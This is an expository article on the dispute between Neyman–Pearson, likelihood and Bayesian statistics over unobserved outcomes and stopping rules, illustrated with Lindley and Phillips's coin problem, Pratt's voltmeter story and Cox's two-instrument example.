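# Neyman–Pearson, likelihood and Bayesian inference: the dispute over unobserved outcomes and optional stopping

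## The same coin tosses under two sampling plans

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data produced partly by chance, and statisticians have long disagreed about how to do it. The significance tests and confidence intervals common in scientific journals descend from work by Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in the 1920s and 1930s. People who use them judge a conclusion by how often the method behind it would mislead over many repetitions of the experiment. Likelihood and Bayesian statisticians think this is the wrong standard for interpreting one particular set of data. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) distinguish accuracy judged before the experiment, which averages a procedure's performance over everything the experiment might produce, from reasoning after the experiment, which uses only the actual observation.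 They favor reasoning after the experiment and say they are not impartial.

The usual illustration is a coin problem from Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976). A Bernoulli process is a sequence of independent trials, each with two possible results and the same chance of success.

### One record, two p-values

A coin lands heads 9 times and tails 3 times. The unknown chance that it lands heads on any one toss is a parameter, written θ (theta). The null hypothesis, the one under test, is that the coin is fair (θ = 1/2). The alternative is that it favours heads (θ > 1/2).

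The record does not show why tossing stopped at the twelfth toss. The experimenter may have decided beforehand to toss 12 times, or to keep tossing until the third tail, which happened to come on toss 12. Each of these is a sampling plan, a rule for collecting data, and the part of the plan that determines when to stop is the stopping rule.

The sampling plan affects the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Because this includes results that did not occur, the calculation requires the sample space, the list of all possible results. Under the twelve-toss plan there are 13 possible results, from no heads to 12. Under the third-tail plan every result has exactly three tails, and the number of heads has no upper limit. The observed result, nine heads and three tails, is the only one on both lists, and the rest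 are the unobserved outcomes.

Under the twelve-toss plan, each particular sequence of 12 tosses has probability 1/4096 if the coin is fair. There are 220 sequences with nine heads, 66 with ten, 12 with eleven and one with twelve, 299 in all, so the p-value is 299/4096, or 0.073.

Under the third-tail plan, the number of heads has no upper limit, so adding up results one at a time would never end. Instead, we can use the fact that the third tail arrives on toss 12 or later exactly when the first 11 tosses contain at most two tails. Of the 2048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, one has no tails, 11 have one tail and 55 have two, so the p-value is 67/2048, or 0.033.

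Researchers commonly call a p-value below 0.05 significant and reject the null hypothesis. By this convention, they would use the same 12 tosses to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair under the third-tail plan, but not under the twelve-toss plan. *A Frequentist Solution to Lindley & Phillips' Stopping Rule Problem* (Kubiak, 2014) quotes Lindley and Phillips as saying that significance "depends heavily on what other results could have been achieved".

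The p-value is 299/4096 under the twelve-toss plan and 134/4096 under the third-tail plan. Both totals include the 79 sequences with two tails or fewer in 12 tosses. They differ by the 165 sequences that have nine heads and three tails but end in a head. These sequences are possible under the twelve-toss plan but not under the third-tail plan, because the experimenter would have stopped at an earlier toss. The observed sequence must have ended in a tail to fit both plans, so the two verdicts differ because of 165 sequences that did not happen.

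This need not embarrass a frequentist, someone who judges inferences by how often the procedure would err. Suppose two experimenters each test a great many fair coins. The first tosses each coin 12 times, rejects it as biased if it lands heads nine or more times, and so wrongly rejects 7.3 per cent of them. The second tosses each coin until the third tail, applies the same cutoff of nine heads, and wrongly rejects 3.3 per cent. The p-values correctly reflect this difference in error rates. Critics dispute whether the difference has any bearing on the particular coin that was tossed.

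### Two likelihoods, one shape

Now drop the assumption that the coin is fair and ask how probable the record is for any value of θ. A particular sequence with nine heads and three tails has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Under the twelve-toss plan 220 sequences give that result, and under the third-tail plan only 55 do, because the last toss has to be a tail and the other two tails can fall anywhere in the first 11. So:

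- twelve-toss plan: 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³
- third-tail plan: 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³

With the data held fixed and θ allowed to vary, each expression is a likelihood function. The two functions differ only by a constant factor of four, so both peak at θ = 3/4, the observed proportion of heads. The constant cancels when the likelihood at one value of θ is divided by the likelihood at another, so the ratio is the same under either plan. The record is about 4.8 times as probable if θ = 3/4 as it is if the coin is fair.

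Kubiak retells the problem with koalas (12 mothers, each with one offspring in the pouch, three of the offspring male) and points out that the data under the two plans are not strictly equivalent. A report that sampling ended with the third male implies that the last animal was male, but a count of three in 12 does not. This extra fact accounts for the factor of four, but it doesn't help to tell one value of θ from another, because given three tails in 12 tosses, the chance that the last toss is a tail is 3/12 whatever θ is. Order would matter if the tosses were not independent, for example if the coin ran in streaks, but all the calculations here assume independence.

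Kubiak accepts that order is irrelevant to a hypothesis about a proportion and concludes that a frequentist should use the twelve-toss calculation, which leaves order out. This rule helps a researcher who has inherited data without knowing how the collector decided to stop. But if the experimenter is known to have tossed until the third tail, 0.073 is not the probability of a result this extreme under the procedure that produced it, which is what a p-value is meant to give.

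A Bayesian also puts probabilities on θ itself. The prior is the probability distribution over θ before the data, and the posterior is the distribution after them. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1. If the prior is flat, so that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally credible, the rescaling divides 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ by 1/13 under the twelve-toss plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ by 1/52 under the third-tail plan. Both give 2860 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, so the posterior probability that θ is 1/2 or less is 0.046 under either plan.

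A different prior would give a different posterior, but the posterior would still be the same under both plans. Goldstein proves this in the lecture notes *The Likelihood Principle* (not Berger and Wolpert's book of the same title) for any two experiments with proportional likelihoods and the same prior. The condition that the priors match is important because some formal rules for choosing a prior depend on the sampling plan.

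### What the dispute is about

The example raises two questions. May a conclusion drawn from the observed outcome depend on outcomes that did not occur? And may it depend on the experimenter's reason for stopping?

Whether unobserved outcomes matter and whether the stopping rule matters are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Anyone who thinks unobserved outcomes don't matter must also think the stopping rule doesn't matter, provided the decision to stop depended only on the tosses already seen, because such a rule only determines which other results were possible. The converse does not hold. A researcher can compute p-values, which depend on unobserved outcomes, while treating every sample size as if it had been fixed in advance. Goldstein remarks that statisticians routinely ignore the experimenter's intentions in this way.

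Goldstein takes an example from the statistician Debabrata Basu in which four people each toss a coin. The first plans to toss exactly ten times, the second until six heads have appeared, the third until three heads come in a row, and the fourth until heads lead tails by two. All four get the sequence T, H, T, T, H, H, T, H, H, H, which ends every experiment at the tenth toss. If the stopping rule matters, a reader of the four identical records may have to draw four different conclusions about the coins.

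The followers of Neyman and Pearson answer yes to both questions. They want procedures with known error rates, and an error rate depends on the whole sampling plan. The p-value is closer to Fisher, who did not share their theory of testing, but it also depends on the sample space. The likelihood school answers no to both. Its members measure evidence by how probable the actual data are under one hypothesis compared with another, which requires no prior. Subjective Bayesians, for whom probability measures a person's degree of belief, also answer no, with some exceptions about stopping. They combine the likelihood with a prior to get a posterior. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, compared this approach with that of Abraham Wald, who had extended Neyman and Pearson's theory to decisions in general. Lindley wrote that Wald needs a sample space, whereas the Bayesian can do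 without one and use a distribution over the parameter.

The sampling plan affects confidence intervals and estimates as well as tests at the 5 per cent level. The physicist Robert Cousins describes two colleagues measuring the efficiency of a trigger, the filter in a particle detector that selects which collisions to keep (Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*). One checks 100 events and finds that 10 pass. The other counts until 10 have passed, which takes 100 events. Their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor of 10, but their frequentist confidence intervals differ slightly, and so do their unbiased estimates, the ones that are right on average over repetitions. The first colleague's unbiased estimate is 10/100. The second's is 9/99, because stopping on a success makes the proportion of events that pass slightly too high on average.

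That is a small correction, but the size of the disagreement varies a good deal in practice. Berger and Wolpert grant that most classical procedures work very well much of the time, except for significance testing and much of sequential analysis, where data arrive in stages. Cousins likewise expects Bayesian and frequentist estimates to be close in many problems, especially with large samples, but he warns that Bayesian and frequentist hypothesis tests can disagree dramatically however much data there is.

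### Evidence, belief and action

Much of the argument is about which question a statistical method is supposed to answer. The statistician Richard Royall separated three: how to interpret the data as evidence, what to believe, and what to do. According to *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, Royall assigned likelihood comparisons to evidence, Bayesian posteriors to belief, and Neyman and Pearson's long-run error rates to action.

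Royall's own illustration is a medical test; the numbers here are invented. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and the test is positive for 95 per cent of sick people and 5 per cent of healthy people. A positive result is 19 times as probable if the patient is ill, so it is evidence of illness. The probability that the patient is ill is still under 2 per cent, because the disease is so rare. Whether to order a second test or to operate depends on further matters, such as how harmful each mistake would be. Someone who calls the positive result evidence of health because the patient is probably healthy is confusing what to believe with what the result is evidence for.

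The same questions can be separated in the coin example. The record favours θ = 3/4 over a fair coin by a factor of 4.8. Whether to believe that the coin is biased also depends on where it came from, such as a bank or a conjuror. A casino that has to accept or reject thousands of coins has good reason to care whether its procedure wrongly rejects 7.3 or 3.3 per cent of the fair ones.

Mayo does not accept Royall's division, under which the two p-values belong to the casino's problem and have no place in a report of evidence. She rejects all three of his assignments and holds that error probabilities are part of the evidence. On her account, data support a claim only if the procedure would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A comparison of likelihoods comes out the same whether the researcher fixed the sample size or kept trying until the result looked significant,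 and Mayo considers this reason enough to reject such comparisons as an account of evidence.

In the comments under the post, Michael Lew, who accepts the likelihood principle, proposed a compromise. He argued that error rates and strength of evidence are separate considerations, like colour and fuel economy when choosing a car, and that it is better to weigh each than to combine them in one adjusted number. Mayo, who had heard people promise before to deal with stopping rules later, replied that "later" has already come when one draws an inference.

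## Neyman–Pearson tests and confidence intervals

Neyman and Pearson's theory of testing rests on error rates, such as the 7.3 and 3.3 per cent of fair coins that the two experimenters wrongly reject. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) introduced the theory with a question from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He had asked whether a group of stars that look close together from the earth forms a real system or came about by chance, and he doubted that a probability calculation could settle the matter. Neyman and Pearson agreed with him about any single group. The angle between two stars can take any value in a continuous range, so each exact value has probability zero, and improbability alone is no sign of a cause other than chance. They were inclined to think that no test based on probability can by itself provide valuable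 evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false.

Neyman and Pearson thought tests could serve as "rules to govern our behaviour". Under such a rule, an investigator might reject a hypothesis whenever some measured quantity exceeds a fixed value, and otherwise accept it. Following the rule doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. But a mathematician can often prove that whoever follows it will reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and will reject false ones often enough.

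### A test as a region of the sample space

Neyman and Pearson treat each possible result as a point in the sample space. A test is a set of these points, the critical region, which the investigator chooses before seeing the data. If the result falls inside the region, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis. Two tests of the same hypothesis on the same data differ only in their critical regions.

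The investigator makes a Type I error by rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and a Type II error by accepting it when some alternative is true. The Type I error rate, or size of the test, is the probability under the null hypothesis that the outcome falls in the critical region. The Type II error rate is the probability under the alternative that the outcome falls outside it. Power is one minus the Type II error rate, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when that alternative is true, so it depends on the alternative. Which error matters more depends on the case. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict, where the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on the danger from released criminals. They leave the balance between the two errors to the investigator.

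A small enough rejection region will make the Type I error rate as low as anyone likes, but many regions have the same size, and some of them are useless. In the twelve-toss plan, a tester who rejects the fair-coin hypothesis on ten or more heads wrongly rejects 1.9 per cent of fair coins, and so does a tester who rejects on two or fewer heads. If the coin lands heads three times in four, the first tester will detect the bias 39 per cent of the time and the second about four times in 100,000. The null hypothesis alone gives no reason to prefer either test, so the theory requires the investigator to state the alternatives.

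The difference is usually less glaring. Neyman and Pearson consider an investigator who has five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean and tests at the 1 per cent level whether the standard deviation is larger than a stated value. If the true standard deviation is twice that value, a test that measures spread around the known mean will fail to detect this 42 per cent of the time. A test that uses the ordinary sample variance, which measures spread around the sample's own average, will fail 49 per cent of the time.

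### The lemma and its proof

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies when the null hypothesis and a single alternative each fix the probability of every outcome, p₀ under the null and p₁ under the alternative. It states that the region made up of all outcomes with p₁ ≥ c·p₀, for some constant c, has at least as much power as any other region of the same size. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* describes the likelihood-ratio test as a most powerful test at its significance level.

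The proof is short. Let W be the region that the lemma recommends and V any other region of the same size. Outcomes that belong to both contribute equally to the power of each, so set them aside. Since W and V have the same size, the parts that remain have the same probability under the null hypothesis. Every outcome that is only in W has p₁ ≥ c·p₀, and every outcome that is only in V lies outside W and so has p₁ < c·p₀. Adding up over the outcomes in each part gives

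P₁(only in W) ≥ c·P₀(only in W) = c·P₀(only in V) ≥ P₁(only in V).

Adding the shared outcomes back to both sides shows that W has at least as much power as V. A region smaller than W can't have more power either, since the equals sign in the middle becomes "greater than".

For the coin, with θ = 3/4 as the alternative, each head multiplies the ratio p₁/p₀ by 1.5 and each tail multiplies it by 0.5. In 12 tosses, each head that replaces a tail triples the ratio, so ranking outcomes by likelihood ratio is the same as ranking them by number of heads. The ranking is the same for any alternative above 1/2, so one region is best against all of them. Neyman and Pearson note that in such a case even knowing the alternatives' exact prior probabilities could not improve the test. If the coin might be biased in either direction, no single region is best, and the investigator needs some further principle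 for choosing one.

### Where the sampling plan enters

The lemma ranks outcomes by likelihood ratio, and the ratio for nine heads and three tails is 4.8 under either sampling plan. The plan affects only the cut-off c, because the two plans have different sample spaces. To find c, the tester adds up the null probabilities of the outcomes in the sample space, starting from the highest ratio and stopping before the total passes 5 per cent.

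| | Twelve tosses | Toss until the third tail |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the fair coin on | 10 or more heads | 12 or more tosses (9 or more heads) |
| Lowest likelihood ratio in the region | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Type I error rate | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Power if θ = 3/4 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Verdict on 9 heads and 3 tails | accept | reject |

Under the twelve-toss plan, adding nine heads to the rejection region would raise the Type I error rate from 0.019 to 0.073. Under the third-tail plan, the region can include nine heads, but adding eight heads as well would raise the rate to 0.055, which is over the limit.

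The power figures do not show that tossing until the third tail is the better experiment. Because the outcomes are discrete, both tests have type I error rates below 5 per cent, and the twelve-toss test's rate is further below. Using a random device to decide borderline cases could bring both rates to exactly 5 per cent. The power would then be 0.54 for the twelve-toss test and 0.51 for the third-tail test.

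The disagreement over the record also depends on fixing the Type I error rate and then maximising power. A tester who instead minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates would use the same likelihood-ratio cutoff c under both plans.

### Confidence intervals

Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, applied the same reasoning to estimation. He insisted that the quantity to be estimated is usually a constant, such as the thousandth decimal of π or the average income of Londoners in 1935, which may be unknown but isn't random. For Neyman, the probability that such a constant lies between two given numbers is either one or zero, and saying so is no help unless we know which it is.

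The endpoints of an interval, however, do vary from sample to sample. Neyman therefore looked for two functions of the data, a lower and an upper limit, such that the interval between them covers the true value with a chosen probability, say 0.99, whatever the true value is. That probability is the confidence coefficient, or coverage. The statistician collects the data, calculates the limits and states that the parameter lies between them. In the long run about 99 per cent of these statements will be correct, even if each one concerns a different quantity and a different kind of data.

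Neyman constructs the intervals from tests. For every possible value of the parameter, he chooses a region of outcomes to accept as compatible with that value, so that the region has probability 0.99 if the value is true. The interval for a given set of data then contains every value whose region includes those data. Neyman requires that every point in the sample space yield an interval, which rules out some natural-looking constructions. In one of his examples, two independent measurements are uniformly distributed between zero and an unknown maximum. One might accept a candidate maximum only if both measurements exceed a small fixed fraction of it, chosen to make the coverage 95 per cent. But if one measurement were less than about a fortieth of the other, every candidate would be rejected and there would be no interval to report. Neyman discards the construction for that reason, even though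 it gives an interval for most samples.

For the coin, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is the value of θ at which the probability of getting at least as many heads as were observed is 0.05. With nine heads and three tails, this limit is about 0.473 if the plan was to toss 12 times and about 0.530 if it was to toss until the third tail. The fair-coin value of 0.5 lies above the first limit and below the second, so the limits agree with the two tests. Because the possible outcomes are discrete, the coverage is at least 95 per cent rather than exactly 95 per cent. If the coin is fair, the lower limit falls at or below the true value in 98.1 per cent of repetitions of the twelve-toss plan and 96.7 per cent of repetitions of the other.

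The 95 per cent confidence level is not the probability that θ is above 0.530. Neyman asks whether, once a sample has given the limits 1 and 2, the probability that the true value lies between them equals the confidence coefficient, and answers "obviously in the negative". He compares the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win over many games. Seeing where the ball has stopped in one game doesn't help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet.

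Fisher thought this refusal was illogical. He argued that if the general formula holds with probability 95 per cent for the symbols, it must still hold when we substitute the observed numbers. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, replied with the example of two throws of a fair coin. The probability that the number of heads equals one is 1/2. If we observe two heads and substitute, we get a probability of 1/2 that two equals one, which is nonsense because the formula applies to a variable and two is a fixed number.

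The two limits for the coin show the same difficulty. If they were read as probabilities about θ, there would be a 95 per cent chance that θ is above 0.473 and also a 95 per cent chance that it is above 0.530, which leaves no chance that it lies in between. Anyone who thinks that the same tosses should produce the same beliefs under either plan must reject at least one of these readings. A Bayesian who starts from the flat prior gets a corresponding limit of about 0.505 under either plan.

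### Inductive behaviour and Fisher's objection

In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) divided the last phase of research into thinking up hypotheses, deducing their consequences, and deciding what to do. The deduction is reasoning, but he called the decision "an act of will". He concluded that "inductive reasoning" was the wrong name for the process and proposed "inductive behavior", meaning the adjustment of our actions to what we observe.

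Neyman took his examples from Fisher's textbook. In one, Fisher tested whether the proportions of coat colours in mice were the same across four series of crosses. He found a p-value below 0.01 and wrote that the departures "are not fortuitous". Neyman objected that this does not follow, because even if the proportions were the same in all four series, such a p-value would occur about once in a hundred times. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk by deciding to behave from then on as if the differences were real.

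Neyman also objected that Fisher always used the same threshold. If a false rejection would have grave consequences, a level of 0.001 may be better than 0.01. In another problem, relaxing the level from 0.01 to 0.05 might raise the chance of detecting an important error from under one half to 0.8, which could justify the extra false rejections. Neyman also thought Fisher was not entitled to conclude much from a large p-value. Fisher had tested whether 33 families of a small crustacean shared the same ratio of black to red eyes, found no significant difference, and declared that effectively all the families agreed. Neyman first wanted to know how likely the test was to miss a difference large enough to matter.

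Fisher, by contrast, reported the p-value as a measure of how badly the data fit the null hypothesis, and expected a scientist to learn something about that hypothesis from it. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (Fisher, 1955), he complained that his critics had reinterpreted tests of significance as "some kind of acceptance procedure", such as a buyer might use to accept or reject batches of goods. He blamed the mistake on mathematicians "without personal contact with the Natural Sciences". Neyman also quotes him mocking the phrase "errors of the second kind", on the grounds that nobody can calculate the frequency of such errors from the null hypothesis alone. Neyman agreed that nobody can, and said this was why a testing problem must specify its alternatives.

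Fisher seems to have been inconsistent about unobserved outcomes. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he defended likelihood as an adequate basis for inductive reasoning about a parameter. The encyclopedia article *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)* points out that this use of likelihood makes outcomes that did not occur irrelevant, and that Fisher at times said so explicitly. Yet the p-value, which he popularised, depends on those outcomes. The coin example is therefore a problem for the evidential interpretation of p-values, but not for Neyman's interpretation.

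The two camps were less sharply divided than this suggests. Mayo (2018), in *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates*, quotes the statistician David Cox as saying that Neyman and Pearson's collaboration seems to have begun as an attempt to clarify Fisher's writing. Pearson did not fully share Neyman's later philosophy. In his reply to Fisher, he denied that Neyman had reinterpreted significance tests in terms of commercial acceptance procedures, and joked that "the original heresy" was a Pearson one. Neyman's student Erich Lehmann argued in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* (Lehmann, 1993) that the theories complement each other in their main practical aspects, despite basic philosophical differences. Researchers who calculate power before an experiment and also report an exact p-value are combining the two.

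### Error rates as a measure of how well a claim was tested

Mayo's position lies between Neyman's and Fisher's. She keeps error probabilities but uses them to interpret the data once they are in. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) give the example of a student who scores very high on a hard exam. Someone who thinks like Neyman would say that always inferring mastery from such a score would rarely be wrong. Mayo and Spanos say that the score is evidence about this student, because a student who had not mastered the material would very probably have scored lower.

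Under their definition, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well had the claim been false. Severity is a property of the test, the result and the claim taken together, not the probability that the claim is true.

Mayo and Spanos consider 100 measurements whose standard deviation is 2. The null hypothesis is that the mean is at most 12, and a tester rejects it if the sample mean exceeds 12.4. The power of this test when the true mean is 12.2 is only 0.169, so on an ordinary reading, acceptance tells us little about whether the mean is as high as 12.2. This power is the same for every accepted result, but severity depends on the observed sample mean. If the sample mean is 12.39, just under the cut-off, the claim that the true mean is at most 12.2 has severity 0.171. If the sample mean is 11.8,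 the severity is 0.977, because a true mean above 12.2 would almost certainly have produced a higher result.

The same calculation shows how little "accept" means for the coin under the twelve-toss plan. The claim that θ is no more than 3/4 has a severity of only 0.39, which is the probability of ten or more heads if θ were 3/4. The claim that the coin favours heads has severity 0.927 under the twelve-toss plan and 0.967 under the third-tail plan, which are the probabilities that a fair coin would have given fewer than nine heads. These two figures are close, so a reader who looked at them would be less inclined to treat one record as a discovery and the other as a failure.

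They still differ, and Mayo thinks they should. Mayo and Spanos say that interpreting a result means considering other values that could have occurred, a step her critics reject. The exam example is persuasive partly because comparing likelihoods leads to the same conclusion, since the high score is much more probable if the student has mastered the material than if not. The example doesn't show that sampling plans matter when the likelihoods are proportional.

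### Declining the question of evidence

A strict follower of Neyman has a simpler answer to Lindley and Phillips's coin example. The two verdicts conflict only if "reject" means that the data are evidence against a fair coin, and the 1933 theory does not give it that meaning. Each experimenter followed a rule with a known error rate, and the two rules gave different instructions, so the example is no objection to the theory.

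But a third person who reads both reports, and has no rule of their own, may want to know what the 12 tosses show about the coin. The strict reader can only tell them how often each experimenter's rule goes wrong. Neyman would say that all serious research ends in a choice between actions, and that the choice rightly depends on each person's own aims and beliefs. He observed that he bought insurance before a flight although he was firmly convinced that the plane would not crash. But to cover pure science, he had to count adopting an attitude as an action, as when astronomers decide to proceed on the assumption that the universe is expanding. Deciding to proceed as if the coin is biased is close to concluding that it is, so it seems fair to ask how well the tosses support that conclusion.

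An accept-or-reject verdict also discards information. Under the twelve-toss plan, ten heads and twelve heads both lead to rejection, although the first result is 14 times as probable under θ = 3/4 as under a fair coin and the second 130 times. Neyman did not always keep to the strict reading. According to Mayo and Spanos, he wrote in 1976 that "accept" was short for having found "no evidence against" the hypothesis. He also wanted researchers to use power after a test to decide whether failing to reject a hypothesis could count as any sort of confirmation of it. Both remarks are about evidence, which is hard to avoid when advising scientists.

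The strict reader must also say which long run the error rate refers to. The lemma identifies the best region in a given sample space, but it doesn't determine what belongs in that space, for instance whether to include readings from an instrument that the experimenter might have used but did not.

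## Outcomes that could have occurred but did not

A p-value adds up the probabilities of a set of outcomes, only one of which occurred. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, complained that researchers may therefore reject a hypothesis that could well be true "because it has not predicted observable results that have not occurred".

The third-tail plan for the coin illustrates what he meant. The fair coin's p-value of 0.033 is the sum of 0.0134 for exactly nine heads and 0.0193 for more than nine. A rival hypothesis might also give exactly nine heads a probability of 0.0134, but give more than nine a probability of 0.04. Its p-value would be 0.0534, so a researcher testing at the 5 per cent level would reject the fair coin and keep the rival. Yet the two hypotheses fit the observed result equally well, and the fair-coin hypothesis did better in one respect,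 because it gave a lower probability to more than nine heads, which did not occur.

A p-value includes outcomes more extreme than the one observed because the probability of the exact result cannot show by itself whether a hypothesis fits. For example, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times has a probability of only 0.025 of landing heads exactly 500 times. A likelihood ratio also avoids this problem, and it does not need unobserved outcomes.

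P-values and likelihoods can disagree sharply. Berger and Wolpert take a single measurement from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/2 and a mean of either −1 or 1. A reading of 0, halfway between the two means, is equally likely under both. Yet its p-value is 0.023 whichever mean is the null hypothesis.

### The voltmeter

The best-known story against using unobserved outcomes in inference comes from the statistician John Pratt, in a 1962 published discussion of a paper by Allan Birnbaum. An engineer draws a random sample of electron tubes and measures their voltages with a meter so accurate that its errors don't matter. The lowest reading is 75 volts and the highest 99. They average 87, and their standard deviation is 4. A statistician calculates the ordinary confidence interval for the mean voltage of all such tubes. Berger and Wolpert retell the story with 25 tubes, which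 gives a 95 per cent interval of 87 ± 1.57 volts if the standard deviation is taken as known.

Later the statistician visits the laboratory and notices that the meter reads only up to 100. No tube reached 100, but any tube with a higher voltage would have read 100, so the statistician says the data need a new analysis. The engineer replies that there is a second meter, equally accurate above 100, which would have been used if any reading had reached the limit. The statistician is relieved and keeps the first interval.

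The next day the engineer calls to say that the second meter was not working during the experiment. The statistician asks whether the engineer would have waited for a repair. The engineer says no, so a new analysis is needed after all. This astounds the engineer, who learned exactly what a working second meter would have shown and thinks its condition is as irrelevant as that of the oscilloscope.

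Each piece of news changes the probability that a tube reads exactly 100, and with it the coverage of the interval:

| What the statistician knows | Reading for a tube at 103 volts | Chance that a tube reads exactly 100, if the true mean is 87 | Coverage of the ordinary interval, if the true mean is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the meter's range | 103 | 0 | 95% |
| The meter stops at 100 | 100 | 0.0006 | about 50% |
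| A second meter was available | 103 | 0 | 95% |
| The second meter was broken | 100 | 0.0006 | about 50% |

The last column shows why the meter's limit matters to the statistician. The interval must have 95 per cent coverage whatever the true mean is. If the true mean were 100, half the tubes would read exactly 100, the average reading would be about 1.6 volts too low, and the ordinary interval would miss the true mean about half the time.

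If the statistician recalculates the interval from the average of these readings, allowing for the limit, its ends move by less than a hundredth of a volt, because almost no tubes would exceed 100 volts if the mean were anywhere near 87. The engineer, however, objects to the reason for the change. The first interval would have been correct if the engineer had been willing to wait for the repair, so the conclusion about the tubes depends on what the engineer would have done about a meter that was never needed.

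Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that when every reading falls below the meter's limit, the likelihood is the same as it would be with an unlimited meter, and only the sampling distribution differs. If a tube had read 100, the limit would matter under all three approaches. The reading would show only that the tube exceeds 100, so the likelihood would have to include the probability of that.

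Berger and Wolpert generalize this into a principle about censoring, the loss of exact values beyond some limit. They hold that an exactly observed value carries the same evidence whether or not censoring was possible. Censoring is common in medical research. In a cancer study that ends after ten years, for example, a patient still alive at the end has a survival time of "more than ten years". If every patient dies within the ten years, the principle implies that the cut-off can be ignored.

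### Two instruments and a coin

Jeffreys and Pratt were criticising frequentists from outside, but frequentists had seen a related difficulty themselves. In Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), a random device decides which of two normal populations to sample. Both have the same unknown mean, but one has a far larger variance, and the experimenter knows which one the device chose. Error Statistics' *67 Years of Cox’s (1958) Chestnut* (2025) presents the example as a fair coin choosing between two measuring instruments, one with variance 1 and the other with variance one million.

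Suppose the experimenter wants to test at the 5 per cent level whether the mean is 0, against the alternative that it is 1,000. The natural procedure is to use the cut-off for the instrument actually used, about 1.64 for the precise one and 1,640 for the imprecise one. Cox calls this the conditional test. But the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applied to the whole experiment including the coin, gives cut-offs of about 5 for the precise instrument and 1,280 for the imprecise one.

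This odd recommendation comes from dividing the Type I error rate unequally between the two instruments. The precise instrument can distinguish 0 from 1,000 almost without error, so a cut-off of 5 brings its Type I error rate practically to zero without reducing power. The imprecise instrument can then have a rate of 10 per cent while the average stays at 5 per cent, which raises overall power from 0.63 to 0.69.

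If an experimenter gets the imprecise instrument and a reading of 1,400, the p-value for that instrument alone is 0.08. Averaged over both instruments it is 0.04, because the precise one would almost never give such a reading if the mean were 0. The result becomes significant because the coin could have fallen the other way. For an experimenter who gets the precise instrument and a reading of 2, averaging instead raises the p-value from 0.023 to 0.26. Error Statistics quotes Cox and Mayo's comment that the lucky investigator is giving up information to rescue the unlucky one, which "makes no sense" as a way to interpret the data at hand.

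Cox's remedy later became known as the weak conditionality principle. If a random device that has no bearing on the parameter chose which experiment to run, and the researcher knows which one it chose, the researcher should judge the result by that experiment alone. The principle is called weak because it covers only mixtures of this kind. In the paper Pratt was discussing, Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts this harmless-looking principle and one other mild assumption must ignore unobserved outcomes altogether.

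Cox also proposed that the sample space should consist, as far as possible, of observations similar to the actual one in every respect that does not help distinguish between values of the parameter. The coin's result is one such respect, because the coin comes up heads half the time whatever the mean is. Fisher called a quantity like this, whose probabilities don't depend on the parameter, an ancillary statistic.

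### Two readings and a 75 per cent interval

The same difficulty can arise without a coin. Berger and Wolpert consider two independent readings of an unknown number θ, each equally likely to be θ − 1 or θ + 1. If the readings are 6 and 8, θ must be 7. If both are 8, θ is either 7 or 9, and the data do not favour either value.

The smallest set that covers θ at least 75 per cent of the time consists of a single number. The statistician reports the number halfway between the readings when they differ, and the reading minus 1 when they agree. The readings differ half the time, and the reported number is then always right. When they agree, it is right half the time. The coverage is therefore 50 + 25 = 75 per cent, whatever θ is.

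But the answer is certain if the readings differ and a guess between two numbers if they agree, so 75 per cent describes neither case. Neyman's roulette owner learns nothing useful from a single game, whereas the statistician here learns from the readings which case has occurred. Berger and Wolpert grant that reporting 75 per cent is technically correct, but call it "rather silly".

A frequentist can avoid this problem by conditioning. Whether the readings agree is an ancillary statistic, since they agree half the time for every θ. By Cox's rule, the statistician should therefore compare an agreeing pair only with other agreeing pairs and report a coverage of 50 per cent. For a pair that differs, the coverage to report is 100 per cent. This goes further than the weak conditionality principle, which covers only cases where an outside device chooses between experiments.

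A statistician who starts dividing the sample space has to decide where to stop. Cox stops at divisions whose probabilities are the same for every value of the parameter, while Berger and Wolpert would continue until only the observed outcome is left.

### Conditioning on the experiment performed

Cox and Mayo reject that last step, saying that a researcher should leave out experiments that nobody performed but keep the outcomes that the performed experiment could have produced. Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, argues that considering outcomes other than the observed one doesn't require considering other experiments. This fully resolves the two-instrument example. The experimenter with the imprecise instrument reports a p-value of 0.08, which still includes the probability of readings above 1,400 that did not occur.

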